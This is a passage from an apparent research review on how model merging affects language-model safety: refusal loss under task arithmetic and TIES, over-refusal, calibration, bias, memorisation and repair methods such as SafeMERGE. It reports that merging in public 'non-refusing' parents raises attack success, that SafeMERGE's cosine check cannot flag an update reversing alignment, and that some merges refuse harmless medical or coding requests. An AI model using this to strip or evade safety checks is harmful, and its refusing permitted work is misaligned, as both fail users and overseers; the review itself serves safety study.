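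On Mistral, the same kind of parent raised attack success from 48.3% to about 65%, as much as the parent without refusals did. Task arithmetic at λ = 1 reproduces the parent, so fine-tuning on mathematics had caused this rise before any merging. Reducing λ to 0.4 helped little, since 81% of the rise remained. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference between Mistral and the other two bases to the strength of the base's alignment. However, Mistral is the only weakly aligned base of the three, and it differs from the others in many other ways.

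A few extra merges at λ = 0.6 make the rule about strong bases less certain. Adding a mathematics parent left Gemma-2-9B's attack success rate at 2% and raised Phi-4-mini's only from 12% to 14%. But it raised Qwen2.5-14B's from 8% to 14%, an increase of more than two standard errors, even though that model had started with a lower rate than the 7B model.

Other harmless parents had small effects on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With a code adapter, attack success was 24%, which is within the noise of the base model's 20%. An adapter trained on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, raised it to 28%, a larger increase than chance would readily explain. Alpaca's examples teach a model to do whatever the user asks, which may weaken refusal more directly than mathematics problems do.

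How much refusal a merge loses also depends on the parent model's own behaviour, which its name doesn't reliably show. Ma and colleagues tested several public versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that their uploaders presented as models that don't refuse. Three had attack success rates of 61%, 63% and 68% on their own, and merging them into the original at λ = 0.6 gave rates of 46%, 47% and 62%. A fourth scored 21%, about the same as the original model, and merging it didn't weaken refusal.

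These results all come from static tests, and adaptive tests of some of the same merges revealed weaknesses that the static tests missed.

### Merging five parents, one of them trained to refuse

The merging method mattered much more in a study where refusal came from one of five parents. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) studied how long to train parents before merging them. They trained adapters for mathematics, code, instruction following, languages and safety on three sizes of Qwen 3.5, with 10,000 examples for each. The safety examples came from BeaverTails.

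They saved each adapter at eight points in its training, from a quarter to five times the number of steps that gave the lowest error on held-out examples. Then they merged all five adapters from the same point and measured how often the merged model refused requests from HarmBench. TIES and DARE-TIES both used a density of 0.5. In this table, a higher refusal rate is safer, and 1× is the usual stopping point.

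| Refusal rate, % | 0.8B, 1× | 2B, 1× | 2B, 3× | 4B, 1× | 4B, 3× | 4B, 5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 7.0 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 25.5 | 17.0 | 6.0 |
| Greedy soup | 6.0 | 12.5 | 9.0 | 23.0 | 17.0 | 7.0 |
| Task arithmetic | 9.0 | 30.0 | 30.5 | 42.0 | 50.0 | 44.0 |
| TIES | 20.0 | 36.0 | 16.5 | 53.5 | 68.5 | 64.0 |
| DARE-TIES | 19.0 | 37.5 | 40.5 | 53.5 | 60.0 | 61.5 |

At four billion parameters, TIES reached a refusal rate of 68.5%, while plain averaging did not exceed 25.5% at any training length. The study doesn't give a refusal rate for the base model or for the safety adapter alone, so the 68.5% doesn't show what share of the adapter's refusals survived merging, and some of the merged model's refusals may come from the base model.

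The results differ from those in SkillSafe-Bench because of where refusal was stored and how many models were merged. In SkillSafe-Bench, refusal was in the base model and the merge had a single task vector, so there was nothing to average and no sign conflict to resolve. All four methods then amount to adding λτ, with some trimming or noise. In the five-adapter merges, plain averaging cut the safety adapter's changes to a fifth of their size. TIES kept a change at full size if it survived trimming and no other adapter had a surviving change to the same parameter. Kozodoi and colleagues similarly explain that averaging dilutes the safety signal, while the more selective methods preserve it.

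Their account leaves out how far merging moves the model. Task arithmetic with equal merge weights moves it in the same direction as a plain average, but further. At the usual stopping point for the 4B model, this alone raised refusal from 25.5% to 42.0%, more than half the gap between plain averaging and TIES. It closed about three quarters of the gap at 2B but hardly any at 0.8B. A larger merge weight can therefore recover much of the refusal lost by averaging, without sign election.

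The averaging results may also be worse than a proper average would give. The 4B base scored 61.6 on mathematics, but the plain average scored 45.6 at the usual stopping point and 20.3 after five times as much training. Plain averages seldom do so much damage, so the program may have averaged the adapters' small matrices instead of their full changes. A model this damaged may also give garbled answers to harmful requests, and garbled answers don't count as refusals.

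Greedy soup refused about as rarely as the plain average. Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that its selection step may have left out the safety adapter because that adapter lowered accuracy. As in the evolutionary search, the selection depended on a score that didn't measure refusal.

They recommend training parents past the usual stopping point before merging with TIES or DARE-TIES. The evidence that this helps refusal is mixed. Longer training helped TIES at 4B, but at 2B, tripling the training length lowered the refusal rate under TIES from 36.0% to 16.5%. The rates are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests 200 test requests and a standard error of about 3.5 points near 50%. The drop at 2B is therefore probably not due to chance, but the difference between 68.5% and 64.0% at 4B could easily be noise. They also ran DARE-TIES with only one mask.

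### The same five skills on raw and aligned bases

Tung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Signature-Guided Capacity Occupancy for Dense Expert Merging*, merged MergeBench parents for the same five skills on both kinds of base, so the two can be compared. They made seven ordinary merges for each base, including a plain average, task arithmetic, TIES, DARE and DARE-TIES. These were a starting point for their own method. Their safety score averages four tests, including XSTest, which also checks for over-refusal, so the score is not a pure refusal rate.

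| Base | Kind of base | Safety score, lowest to highest of seven merges |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Raw pretrained | 40.4–44.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | Aligned | 61.9–73.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Aligned | 74.4–85.2 |

Merges on the aligned bases were much safer, as expected from the formulas at the start of this section. Size can't be the whole reason, since Gemma-2-2B-it is smaller than the raw Llama model. But the model families and the parents' training also differ, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the base alone.

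On the raw base, the choice of method hardly mattered. The plain average scored 42.2, TIES 43.8 and DARE 44.6. As in the study by Kozodoi and colleagues, only one of the five parents was a safety model. XSTest may hide part of a difference between methods, because a model that refuses less can do better on the test's harmless requests. The merge weights and the type of fine-tuning may also have differed between the two studies. Whatever the reason, the large advantage of TIES over averaging in the Qwen 3.5 merges does not hold for all merges with one safety parent.

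Task arithmetic gave the lowest safety score on both aligned bases, 74.4 on Llama and 61.9 on Gemma, compared with 80.3 and 73.9 for the plain average. A larger step away from an aligned base multiplies the parents' drift, which could explain the low scores. But on Llama, task arithmetic also scored 27.9 on coding, less than half the plain average's 58.1, so the merge may have damaged the model in general, including its safety.

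Safety also suffered more than most other skills in these merges. Tung and colleagues compared each of the 21 merged models with its best parent for each skill. The average shortfall was 23.0 points for instruction following, 16.8 for safety, 9.5 for coding, 9.1 for mathematics and 2.3 for languages.

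## Harm recognition, over-refusal and other safety properties

Safety training can teach a model to refuse harmful requests, judge how harmful a request is, answer harmless requests that sound dangerous, or keep private training data out of its answers. A merge can keep one of these properties and lose another, so a high refusal rate is weak evidence that the merged model has kept the others.

### A merge that refused but no longer graded

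In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) merged two fine-tunes of Gemma-3-1B-IT, an aligned Google model with one billion parameters. They trained one parent on CARES, a set of medical prompts, to grade each prompt's harmfulness from 0 to 3. They trained the other on WildJailbreak, a set of 262,000 examples, to refuse adversarial prompts (harmful requests worded to get past refusals). They merged the two in MergeKit with equal weights.

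| | Correct grades, % | Adversarial prompts refused, % | Harmless prompts refused, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.3 | 28.7 | 7.1 |
| Grading parent | 77.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Refusal parent | 0.8 | 88.0 | 26.2 |
| Plain average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 19.0 |
| SLERP | 12.9 | 81.2 | 19.5 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 25.7 |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 27.1 |

Every merge kept most of the refusal parent's resistance to adversarial prompts but lost any usable ability to grade. SLERP and plain averaging gave almost the same results, as expected for nearly parallel weights (cosine similarity was above 0.99987 in every layer).

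Random guessing among four grades would be right about 25% of the time, so a model that scores 0.6% is probably not giving grades at all. It may be refusing the prompt or answering it instead. The base model scored only 0.3%, presumably for the same reason. The test therefore can't show whether a model has lost the ability to judge harm or has only stopped giving grades. Comparing the probabilities the merged model assigns to the four grades would help to tell these apart.

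### Why refusal won

The two task vectors were nearly at right angles, with a cosine of 0.011, and Choudhary and colleagues blame a difference in their size rather than opposing directions. In every layer, the refusal vector was four to five times as long as the grading vector (0.84 to 1.41, against 0.20 to 0.35). The refusal parent had trained on about 29 times as many examples, which at their settings means up to 49,000 training steps, against about 1,700 for the grading parent. Because TIES chooses signs by the size of the changes, the refusal vector's sign was kept in 73.5% of sign conflicts.

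This explanation fits TIES better than plain averaging, which halves both parents' changes regardless of their length. With averaging, half of the refusal change may have been enough to keep the model refusing, while half of the grading change was too little to keep it grading. Alternatively, the refusal change may have disturbed the weights that grading depended on, since even when halved it was at least twice as long as the full grading change. Adding half of the grading change alone to the base model would show which explanation is right.

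The refusal vector also won fewer sign conflicts than its length would suggest. If the entries of both task vectors were normally distributed, a vector four to five times as long as the other would win 84% to 87% of conflicts. A few very large entries probably account for part of the refusal vector's extra length. The grading vector won more than a quarter of the conflicts, but grading still scored only 0.6% under TIES.

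Song and Zheng recommend TIES for merging models aligned to different values because it preserves the dominant alignment signal in each weight. In the Gemma merges, that signal was refusal, so preserving it worked against the other safety skill.

Choudhary and colleagues also looked for the damage in the model's 104 attention heads, the separate units within its attention blocks. They searched for the smallest set of heads that each model needed for its task. The grading parent needed 76 and the refusal parent 63, with 46 in both sets. After plain averaging, the merged model's set still included 43% of the heads that only grading had needed and 82% of those that only refusal had needed. DARE-TIES reversed this pattern, keeping 60% of the grading-only heads and 29% of the refusal-only heads, yet it had the highest refusal rate and almost no correct grades. The share of heads kept was therefore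 a poor guide to behaviour.

### The rerun with equal amounts of data

To test their explanation, the team retrained the refusal parent on 9,000 examples, the same number used for the grading parent, and repeated the merges. The share of the refusal parent's changes larger than 0.002 fell from 0.10% to 0.002%.

| | Correct grades, % | Adversarial prompts refused, % | Harmless prompts refused, % |
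|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal parent, 9,000 examples | 0.4 | 77.0 | 30.9 |
| Plain average | 10.5 | 58.8 | 18.1 |
| SLERP | 10.5 | 58.8 | 18.1 |
| TIES | 0.4 | 69.2 | 20.9 |
| DARE-TIES | 20.0 | 29.2 | 7.6 |

The refusal results support the explanation, since the plain average kept 88% of the refusal parent's gain over the base model with the large refusal change and 62% with the smaller one. The grading results mostly don't support it. If size were the main cause, grading should have recovered, but it stayed below chance under every method and fell slightly under plain averaging.

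DARE-TIES gave the most correct grades of any merge, which Choudhary and colleagues count in favour of their account. However, its refusal rates on both harmful and harmless prompts were almost identical to the base model's, so it had lost nearly everything the refusal training added. Its grades were still less accurate than guessing, and a different random mask might have given a different result.

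They acknowledge that the rerun changed two things at once, because the retrained parent was also worse at refusing. Scaling the original task vectors to the same length before merging would be a cleaner test, which they leave to future work. They also used equal merge weights throughout, so it is unknown whether a higher weight for the grading parent would have preserved its grading skill. The evidence comes from one small model and one pair of tasks. Larger models often merge better, so they may behave differently.

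### Over-refusal

All four merges in the original experiment refused 19.0% to 27.1% of harmless prompts, compared with 7.1% for the base model. The plain-average merge refused them about a quarter less often than the refusal parent did, while the TIES and DARE-TIES merges refused them at nearly the same rate as that parent.

A general tendency to refuse raises the refusal rate on harmful and harmless prompts alike, so the gap between the two rates better measures whether a model can tell them apart. The gap was 21.6 points for the base model, 61.8 for the refusal parent, 62.1 for the plain average, 56.5 for TIES and 58.2 for DARE-TIES. The merged models still distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones in their refusals, even though they couldn't produce a grade, so the paper's claim that recognition collapsed into broad refusal is too strong.

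A merged model can also refuse harmless requests while helping with harmful ones. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes ordinary merges that sometimes declined to discuss basic medical triage or how to make code faster, yet gave technical hints in reply to harmful prompts. These are selected examples, without rates, from a paper that proposes a competing method. Still, they show why a single score averaged over harmful and harmless prompts can hide both faults.

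### Merging an aligned model back towards its base

Safety training can make a model overconfident. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Expected calibration error is the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, averaged across groups of answers with similar confidence, so zero is ideal.

In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) tried to repair calibration by merging aligned models with the pretrained models they came from. Most of their merges used SLERP. In the Gemma-3-12B table below, t = 0 is the pretrained model and t = 1 is the aligned one. Higher ToxiGen scores are safer, and higher WMDP scores mean more hazardous knowledge.

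| t | Calibration error, MMLU-Pro | Accuracy, MMLU-Pro | IFEval | ToxiGen | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.024 | 42.4 | 19.4 | 43.2 | 56.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.173 | 44.1 | 35.5 | 43.2 | 57.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.265 | 44.1 | 47.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.352 | 43.2 | 55.5 | 54.6 | 58.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.430 | 41.4 | 76.2 | 58.2 | 58.3 |
| 1 | 0.533 | 39.8 | 77.1 | 86.4 | 56.4 |

The midpoint merge had half the calibration error of the aligned model and scored higher on MMLU-Pro than either parent. But it had lost half of the gain in instruction following, and its ToxiGen score was no better than the pretrained model's.

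The result at t = 0.9 is more worrying, because this merge followed instructions almost as well as the aligned model but had lost 65% of its gain on ToxiGen. For Qwen2.5-7B, the ToxiGen score fell from 82.8 to 58.1 at the same setting, slightly below the pretrained model's 60.3. A user who tried either model on everyday tasks might not notice the difference.

It is less clear what the ToxiGen scores measure. *ToxiGen* is a Microsoft Research dataset for measuring toxic language, and Hu and colleagues say they tested generated toxicity but don't explain how they scored it. They ran their evaluations with the LM Evaluation Harness, in which the ToxiGen task is to judge whether a given statement is hateful. If they used that task, the lower scores mean that the merged models were worse at recognising hate speech, not necessarily that they wrote more toxic text. Gemma's score stayed within 0.1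 points from t = 0 to t = 0.5, as it would if the model gave the same answer to nearly every question.

WMDP scores changed little, staying between 56.2 and 58.8 for Gemma and between 58.4 and 62.5 for Qwen. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. A model can choose the right answer and still refuse to explain it to a user, so the stable scores show only that merging largely preserved this knowledge. Refusals normally keep it from users, but neither test measures how often a model refuses harmful requests.

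### Is the public base model a safety floor?

Hu and colleagues argue that these merges add no new risk because the pretrained model is already public and any merge between it and its aligned version is at least as safe. They call the pretrained model a "Safety Floor".

The paper's own results contradict the claim that no merge can be less safe than the pretrained model. All nine Qwen merges scored lower on ToxiGen than the pretrained model, at 57.8 to 59.3 against 60.3. On WMDP, Qwen merges reached 62.5 against 60.8, and every Gemma merge scored above the pretrained model. These differences are small and some may be noise, but the arithmetic of merging does not rule out larger ones. The paper's main finding, that a merge can be more accurate than both of its parents, could also apply to dangerous knowledge.

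Even if the floor held on every test, releasing the merge could still add risk. A pretrained model continues text and often ignores instructions, as Gemma's IFEval score of 19.4 shows. The merge at t = 0.9 scored 76.2, so any harmful knowledge it contains is much easier to use. Toxicity and knowledge tests don't measure how much skill a person needs to get help from each model.

The comparison with the pretrained model is also irrelevant to most users, who will use a better-calibrated version of a chat model in place of that chat model. For them, the ToxiGen score falls from 86.4 to 58.2.

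The argument is stronger for people who set out to misuse a model, because they can download both sets of weights and make the same merge themselves, so a published merge saves them little work. The argument applies only if the pretrained model is public, and it doesn't cover merges that include a third model. Hu and colleagues advise rigorous safety testing of any merge before use, which would hardly be necessary if the floor were enough to ensure safety.

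### Honesty and social bias

Apart from calibration, no one seems to have measured honesty in ordinary merges, for example by testing whether a merged chat model misleads users more often than its parents do. Some researchers have merged models trained separately for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but they were trying to combine those qualities. TruthfulQA scores are a poor substitute for direct measurements, since even the badly damaged merges in Maiti and colleagues' study scored well.

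Research on social bias has mostly used merging as a way to reduce it. Shirafuji, Saito and Kimura (2025), in *An Empirical Survey of Model Merging Algorithms for Social Bias Mitigation*, trained 13 models on stereotyped sentences and reversed the resulting weight changes to make what they call a bias-inverted model:

θ_inverted = 2θ − θ_biased

They then merged each original model with its inverted version. In a straight-line merge, this amounts to subtracting a fraction of the bias task vector. Plain averaging and SLERP reduced bias modestly on three tests, and the team recommends SLERP with 20% to 30% of the inverted model.

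TIES sometimes appeared to remove much more bias, but it also damaged the models. On ReCoRD, a reading test, the average score fell from 0.854 to 0.214, compared with 0.823 for plain averaging at 50%. A model that can't understand a passage may show little bias because its answers no longer depend on what it reads. The TIES scores were the same at 10% and 50% on all eight language tasks, so the setting apparently had no effect. MergeKit divides by the total merge weight, which would cause this because it always restores a single task vector to full strength.

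In *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez, Naganuma and colleagues (2025) found that merging Llama-2-7B models for hate-speech detection shifted errors between groups of people. They trained a separate model on posts about each group, added up the task vectors, and compared how often the merged model flagged posts about each group and how often it was wrong. For five of seven gender groups, the merged model was fairer than a single model fine-tuned on all the posts, but this was true for only three of eight racial groups.

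Adding one more group's task vector to the jointly trained model had mixed effects. The vector for men made the model fairer overall. The one for Native Americans made it less fair but left accuracy unchanged, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the harm. Some groups had fewer than 200 posts, so the results for single groups are uncertain.

None of this shows how merging, for example, a coding model with a medical one affects bias. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) raised the question of whether merged models inherit their parents' biases and called for thorough audits. For ordinary merges of chat models, the question still seems open.

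### Memorised text

The same ethics statement raised the question of whether merging makes models forget rare examples. *Fuse to Forget* (Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava, 2023) found that it often does when only one parent model has learned those examples. The paper proposed a general rule that averaging preserves what the parents share and weakens what only one of them has learned.

Their bias test fits the rule. They trained one BERT classifier on tweets with a built-in age bias and another on tweets with a gender bias. Averaging the two cut the gap in predictions between age groups from 0.185 to 0.063 and between genders from 0.122 to 0.047, while lowering accuracy by less than one point. However, each parent also introduced a bias that the other lacked.

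To test memorisation, they fine-tuned three copies of GPT-2 on 3,000 news articles each, 1,000 of which were common to all three. The score compares the probabilities that the original GPT-2 and the tested model assign to an article. A score of 1 means no more memorisation than in the original model, and lower scores mean more memorisation.

| | Articles that only model A saw | Articles that all three saw |
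|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Model A | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Model B | 1.50 | 0.22 |
| Average of all three | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| One model trained on all the articles | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Averaging weakened the memory of articles that only one parent had seen, but barely affected memory of the shared ones. Zaman and colleagues present this as a possible privacy measure, provided that personal details don't recur across the parents' training data. The protection is partial, since 0.66 is still well below 1. Model B had not memorised model A's articles at all, but the merged model partly had. Merging in a stranger's fine-tune may likewise bring in some of its private data.

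These experiments tested only weighted averages of small, old models. TIES doesn't dilute changes that only one parent has, so it might preserve more memorised text. No one appears to have tested this on current chat models.

### Knowledge removed by unlearning

Unlearning is further training that removes particular knowledge from a model, such as private records or instructions for making a weapon. If only one parent has been through unlearning, averaging weakens its effect, just as it weakens refusal training. The other parent also still has the knowledge.

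The closest evidence comes from image models, and it is more encouraging than the arithmetic. In *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models* (2025), the researchers made one CLIP model forget ships and another forget airplanes. Merging the two produced a model that had forgotten both. Adding a third model that had forgotten cats also worked. The merged model did worse on most other classes too, so some of the forgetting may have been general damage.

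Other studies use merging for unlearning. The survey *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond* (2024) describes subtracting a task vector trained on the unwanted material, and *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) combines two language models with complementary unlearning results. In an image test, *NegMerge* (2024) compared merged models with a model retrained without the unwanted data. The average gap was 1.96 for the model made with TIES and 1.75 for the one made by plain averaging.

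All of these merges were designed to make a model forget. No published study seems to have merged a language model whose hazardous knowledge had been removed with an ordinary fine-tune that still has it, then measured how much of that knowledge returned.

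## Merging so that safety is kept or restored

Merging can also preserve or restore a model's refusals. The methods differ mainly in what the user must already have. The simplest needs only the aligned model from which fine-tuning started, while others need an aligned counterpart of an expert model, a reference model trained on safety data, or the safety data itself. Nearly all the evidence comes from static tests. Hardly any of the main results include over-refusal, so a method that appears to improve safety may also make the model refuse harmless requests more often.

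### Averaging a fine-tuned model back towards its aligned base

Fine-tuning an aligned model can weaken its refusals even when the training examples are harmless. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* repairs this by interpolating between the model before fine-tuning and the model after it:

θ = (1 − λ) θ_base + λ θ_tuned = θ_base + λτ

This is task arithmetic with a single parent and λ below 1. It leaves the base model's refusal training intact and scales down the weight changes behind the new skill and the drift in refusal by the same factor. The method therefore helps only if the model still performs the task at a λ low enough to remove most of the drift's effect.

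The team fine-tuned three aligned models on four tasks, with three training runs for each combination. They tried λ from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the value with the best task score on validation data. A classifier judged the models' answers to HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests. The table shows six of the twelve combinations. Medical and tool-use scores measure similarity to reference answers from 0 to 1, and the other task scores are percentages.

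| | Attack success, aligned base, % | Fine-tuned, % | Averaged back, % | Task score, fine-tuned | Task score, averaged back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, reasoning | 1.2 | 12.4 | 6.4 | 67.8 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, medical | 1.2 | 38.9 | 4.1 | 0.571 | 0.574 |
| Llama-3-8B, code | 1.2 | 11.7 | 4.3 | 74.2 | 75.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning | 9.1 | 17.9 | 12.3 | 65.9 | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medical | 9.1 | 12.4 | 11.1 | 0.575 | 0.572 |
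| Qwen2.5-7B, tool use | 9.1 | 8.1 | 9.4 | 0.937 | 0.949 |

On Llama, averaging removed 54% to 92% of the rise in attack success on these three tasks and slightly raised the task scores. The repair was weaker on Qwen, although fine-tuning had also done less damage there. Averaging also restored most of Llama's lost ability to follow precise instructions. Dropout and weight decay, two common ways of limiting change during training, did not reliably protect refusals. On Llama's reasoning task, they gave attack success rates of 36.0% and 30.7%, far above the 12.4% for ordinary fine-tuning.

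The paper also tried SLERP and DARE in place of linear interpolation. On Llama's medical task, their merges had attack success rates of 24.3% and 23.4%, compared with 4.1% for linear interpolation. The more likely cause is λ, which the team chose separately for each method by task score alone. SLERP and DARE also had higher medical scores (0.579 and 0.576), as they would if validation had picked a larger λ for them. The methods themselves are an unlikely cause, because a model and its fine-tune are nearly parallel, so SLERP should give almost the same weights as linear interpolation, and DARE leaves the expected weight change the same.

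Anyone using this method should therefore score the model at each λ on both harmful requests and the task, then choose among the values that pass both. The method takes almost no effort to try, but its success depends on how refusal changes with λ. In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, Mistral still showed most of the increase in attack success at λ = 0.4, so restoring its safety by averaging would have meant removing most of the new skill too.

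### Adding an aligned counterpart to an expert

Averaging back isn't possible when the expert came from a raw pretrained model, because that base has no refusal training to return to. There may, however, be an aligned chat model made from the same base. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, add the two task vectors to the base, a method they call MergeAlign:

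θ = θ_base + τ_domain + τ_aligned

The refusal training keeps a merge weight of 1, where a plain average would halve it.

Thakkar and colleagues merged Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a medical expert and, separately, with a finance expert, both made from the raw Llama-3-8B. The medical results are below. As an alternative to merging, the team trained the expert with ORPO, which uses pairs of better and worse answers.

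| | Average of five medical tests | Safe answers, BeaverTails, % | Safe answers, red-team requests, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expert | 61.4 | 67.8 | 29.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.1 | 99.3 | 98.8 |
| SLERP | 62.2 | 95.5 | 92.3 |
| Expert trained further with ORPO | 59.8 | 81.5 | 45.8 |
| MergeAlign | 61.3 | 99.7 | 98.3 |

MergeAlign matched the aligned model on both safety tests and the medical expert model on the average medical score. SLERP scored slightly higher than MergeAlign on medicine and slightly lower on safety, which fits its smaller share of the alignment changes. Reducing MergeAlign's merge weights below 1 made the results worse.

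The averages hide some losses. In finance, the mean fell only from 74.5 to 74.1, but the merged model lost 6.8 points on answering questions about financial reports and 5.4 on finding names in text. A gain of 8.8 points on judging the tone of financial phrases offset most of these losses. For a company that needs one of these skills, the score for that skill is more useful than the mean.

The method also fails for some experts. With Qwen2.5 models, a code expert became safer and lost little coding ability, but a mathematics expert became less safe and worse at mathematics. Thakkar and colleagues suspect that mathematical reasoning is unusually sensitive to changes in the weights. Dropping half of each task vector with DARE improved both scores a little, but not enough to fix the merge. Adding two full task vectors is also a large change to the weights, and earlier merges with λ = 1 failed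 in similar ways.

The evaluation did not cover refusals of harmless requests. This omission matters for a medical model because patients ask about overdoses and poisons for good reasons. The team plans to build safety tests for each field.

### Blending in a safety-tuned reference where a layer has drifted

Both of these methods treat every layer alike, whereas *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) changes only the layers whose updates look unsafe. It starts from an aligned model and an adapter trained on that model for a task. A second adapter, trained on 100 to 2,500 harmful requests paired with safe answers, serves as the safety reference and can be reused for other tasks.

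The method then needs a way to decide which layers have drifted. For every adapted matrix, it takes the difference between the aligned model and its raw pretrained version,

V = W_aligned − W_raw

and uses it to build a matrix C that strengthens the directions that alignment training changed most:

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

The test is the cosine between the task adapter's change, ΔW_task, before and after multiplication by C:

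c = cos(ΔW_task, CΔW_task)

If c is below a threshold, SafeMERGE replaces the change with a blend of the two adapters:

ΔW = αΔW_task + (1 − α)ΔW_safe

SafeMERGE blends only the matrices it flags and leaves the task adapter's other changes as they were. The best thresholds for flagging were 0.70 for Llama-2, 0.75 for Llama-3.1 and 0.65 for Qwen-2. The best values of α, the task adapter's weight in the blend, were 0.7 or 0.8, so even a flagged matrix keeps most of its task training. SafeMERGE blended 28 or 29 of the 64 matrices that the adapters changed in the Llama models, and 34 of the 56 in the Qwen models.

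The table gives results for adapters trained on GSM8K. The harmful-answer rates are for responses to DirectHarm, a fixed list of harmful requests. "Mixed data" means the team trained one adapter on the mathematics examples plus 2,500 safety examples.

| | Harmful answers, aligned start, % | Task adapter, % | Mixed data, % | SafeMERGE, % | GSM8K, task adapter | Mixed data | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
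| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 5.0 | 27.8 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 27.4 | 26.0 | 27.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 11.3 | 28.3 | 12.5 | 8.8 | 78.2 | 77.4 | 78.5 |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 18.2 | 25.3 | 13.7 | 8.2 | 70.1 | 72.7 | 72.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.2 | 22.1 | 12.5 | 10.1 | 77.0 | 77.8 | 78.4 |

SafeMERGE reduced the rate of harmful answers to near or below the aligned model's, and mathematics scores barely fell. Three of the four merged models were safer than the models they started from, because the reference model had extra safety training. General knowledge and instruction following stayed within about half a point of the aligned model. These results may be slightly optimistic, since SafeMERGE appears to have tuned its thresholds and blending weights on the same tests it reports.

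The cosine test can't detect updates that oppose the safety direction, although the paper says that low values pick out both these and updates at right angles to it. Reversing the sign of ΔW_task also reverses CΔW_task, so their cosine, c, stays the same. It can't be negative either, because the inner product of ΔW_task and CΔW_task equals the squared length of VᵀΔW_task divided by ‖V‖. An update that undid the alignment training could therefore get a high cosine and pass as safe. Djuhera and colleagues tested adapters trained on harmless data, so their results are no evidence that the method would catch a parent altered to stop refusing.

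They did compare the cosine with a simpler trigger, the distance that fine-tuning had moved each matrix. With distance as the trigger, the Llama-3.1 merge scored only 42.1 on GSM8K, and 17.4% of its answers were harmful. The untouched aligned model scored 73.8 on GSM8K, so something other than a poor choice of layers probably damaged this merge, and the comparison only weakly supports the cosine.

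TIES also did badly as the blending step. With Qwen-2.5, the merged model scored 56.7 on GSM8K and gave harmful answers 15.5% of the time, close to the aligned model's 54.6 and 14.2%, as if little of either adapter remained. DARE gave nearly the same results as linear blending.

A user without safety data could try Safe LoRA, an earlier method that uses the same matrix C to project the adapter's changes and needs no safety-tuned reference. In this study it preserved mathematics well but left 10.2% to 22.3% of answers harmful. Djuhera and colleagues also compared SafeMERGE with averaging the fine-tuned and aligned models, and report that averaging left 9.5% to 17.7% of answers harmful. That comparison is hard to interpret because their formula adds half of the aligned model's weights to the whole fine-tuned model. This would increase the shared weights by half and probably ruin the model,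 yet MMLU scores barely changed, so they presumably ran something closer to an ordinary average.

### Adding refusals to the search for merge weights

When merging several parent models, the user can keep the merging formula but change how its settings are chosen. When Hammoud and colleagues ran automatic searches that scored candidates only on questions from the experts' fields, the merged models refused less often. Their remedy is to treat refusal as another skill the search must preserve.

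They first had a language model write harmful requests and put each one to every parent. A classifier picked out the refusals, and the team kept one refusal for each request, discarding requests that no parent had refused. Using these refusals together with the experts' own questions and answers, the evolutionary search then looked for the merge settings that minimised

L = L_safety + 0.3 L_expert

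where each term measures how badly the merged model predicts the stored answers. The searches used 1,000 examples of each kind and 100 rounds. The table gives the percentage of safe answers to BeaverTails requests.

| | Grid search, chosen by accuracy | Automatic search, expert questions only | Automatic search with refusals added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 and OpenBioLLM, TIES | 89.3 | 79.8 | 96.0 |
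| Llama 3 and OpenBioLLM, DARE-TIES | 89.3 | 80.1 | 96.1 |
| Mistral and MAmmoTH-2, DARE-TIES | 72.9 | 60.6 | 78.3 |
| Mistral, MAmmoTH-2 and WizardMath, TIES | 76.5 | 49.1 | 76.6 |
| Mistral, MAmmoTH-2 and WizardMath, DARE-TIES | 72.8 | 48.3 | 81.1 |

The DARE-TIES gains, from 80.1% to 96.1% for Llama 3 and OpenBioLLM and from 48.3% to 81.1% for the three parents, are measured against a search that had itself damaged safety. Against the plain grid search, they shrink to 6.8 and 8.3 points, and the TIES merge of three parents gained nothing. The comparison lacks a grid search that also takes refusals into account, so the results don't show how much of the benefit needs the evolutionary search and how much comes from considering safety when choosing the settings.

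The loss of accuracy was small. When Llama 3 and OpenBioLLM were merged with DARE-TIES, accuracy in biology and medicine was 73.8 with or without the refusals. Longer searches improved safety but reduced accuracy. With TIES, extending the search from 100 to 200 rounds raised safe answers from 96.0% to 97.3% and lowered accuracy from 73.6 to 72.2.

Small amounts of data may be enough, since 200 examples of each kind gave 95.6% safe answers, 500 gave 93.0% and 1,000 gave 96.0%. The dip at 500 suggests that repeated searches can differ by a few points. Replacing the generated examples with real ones from public datasets made almost no difference.

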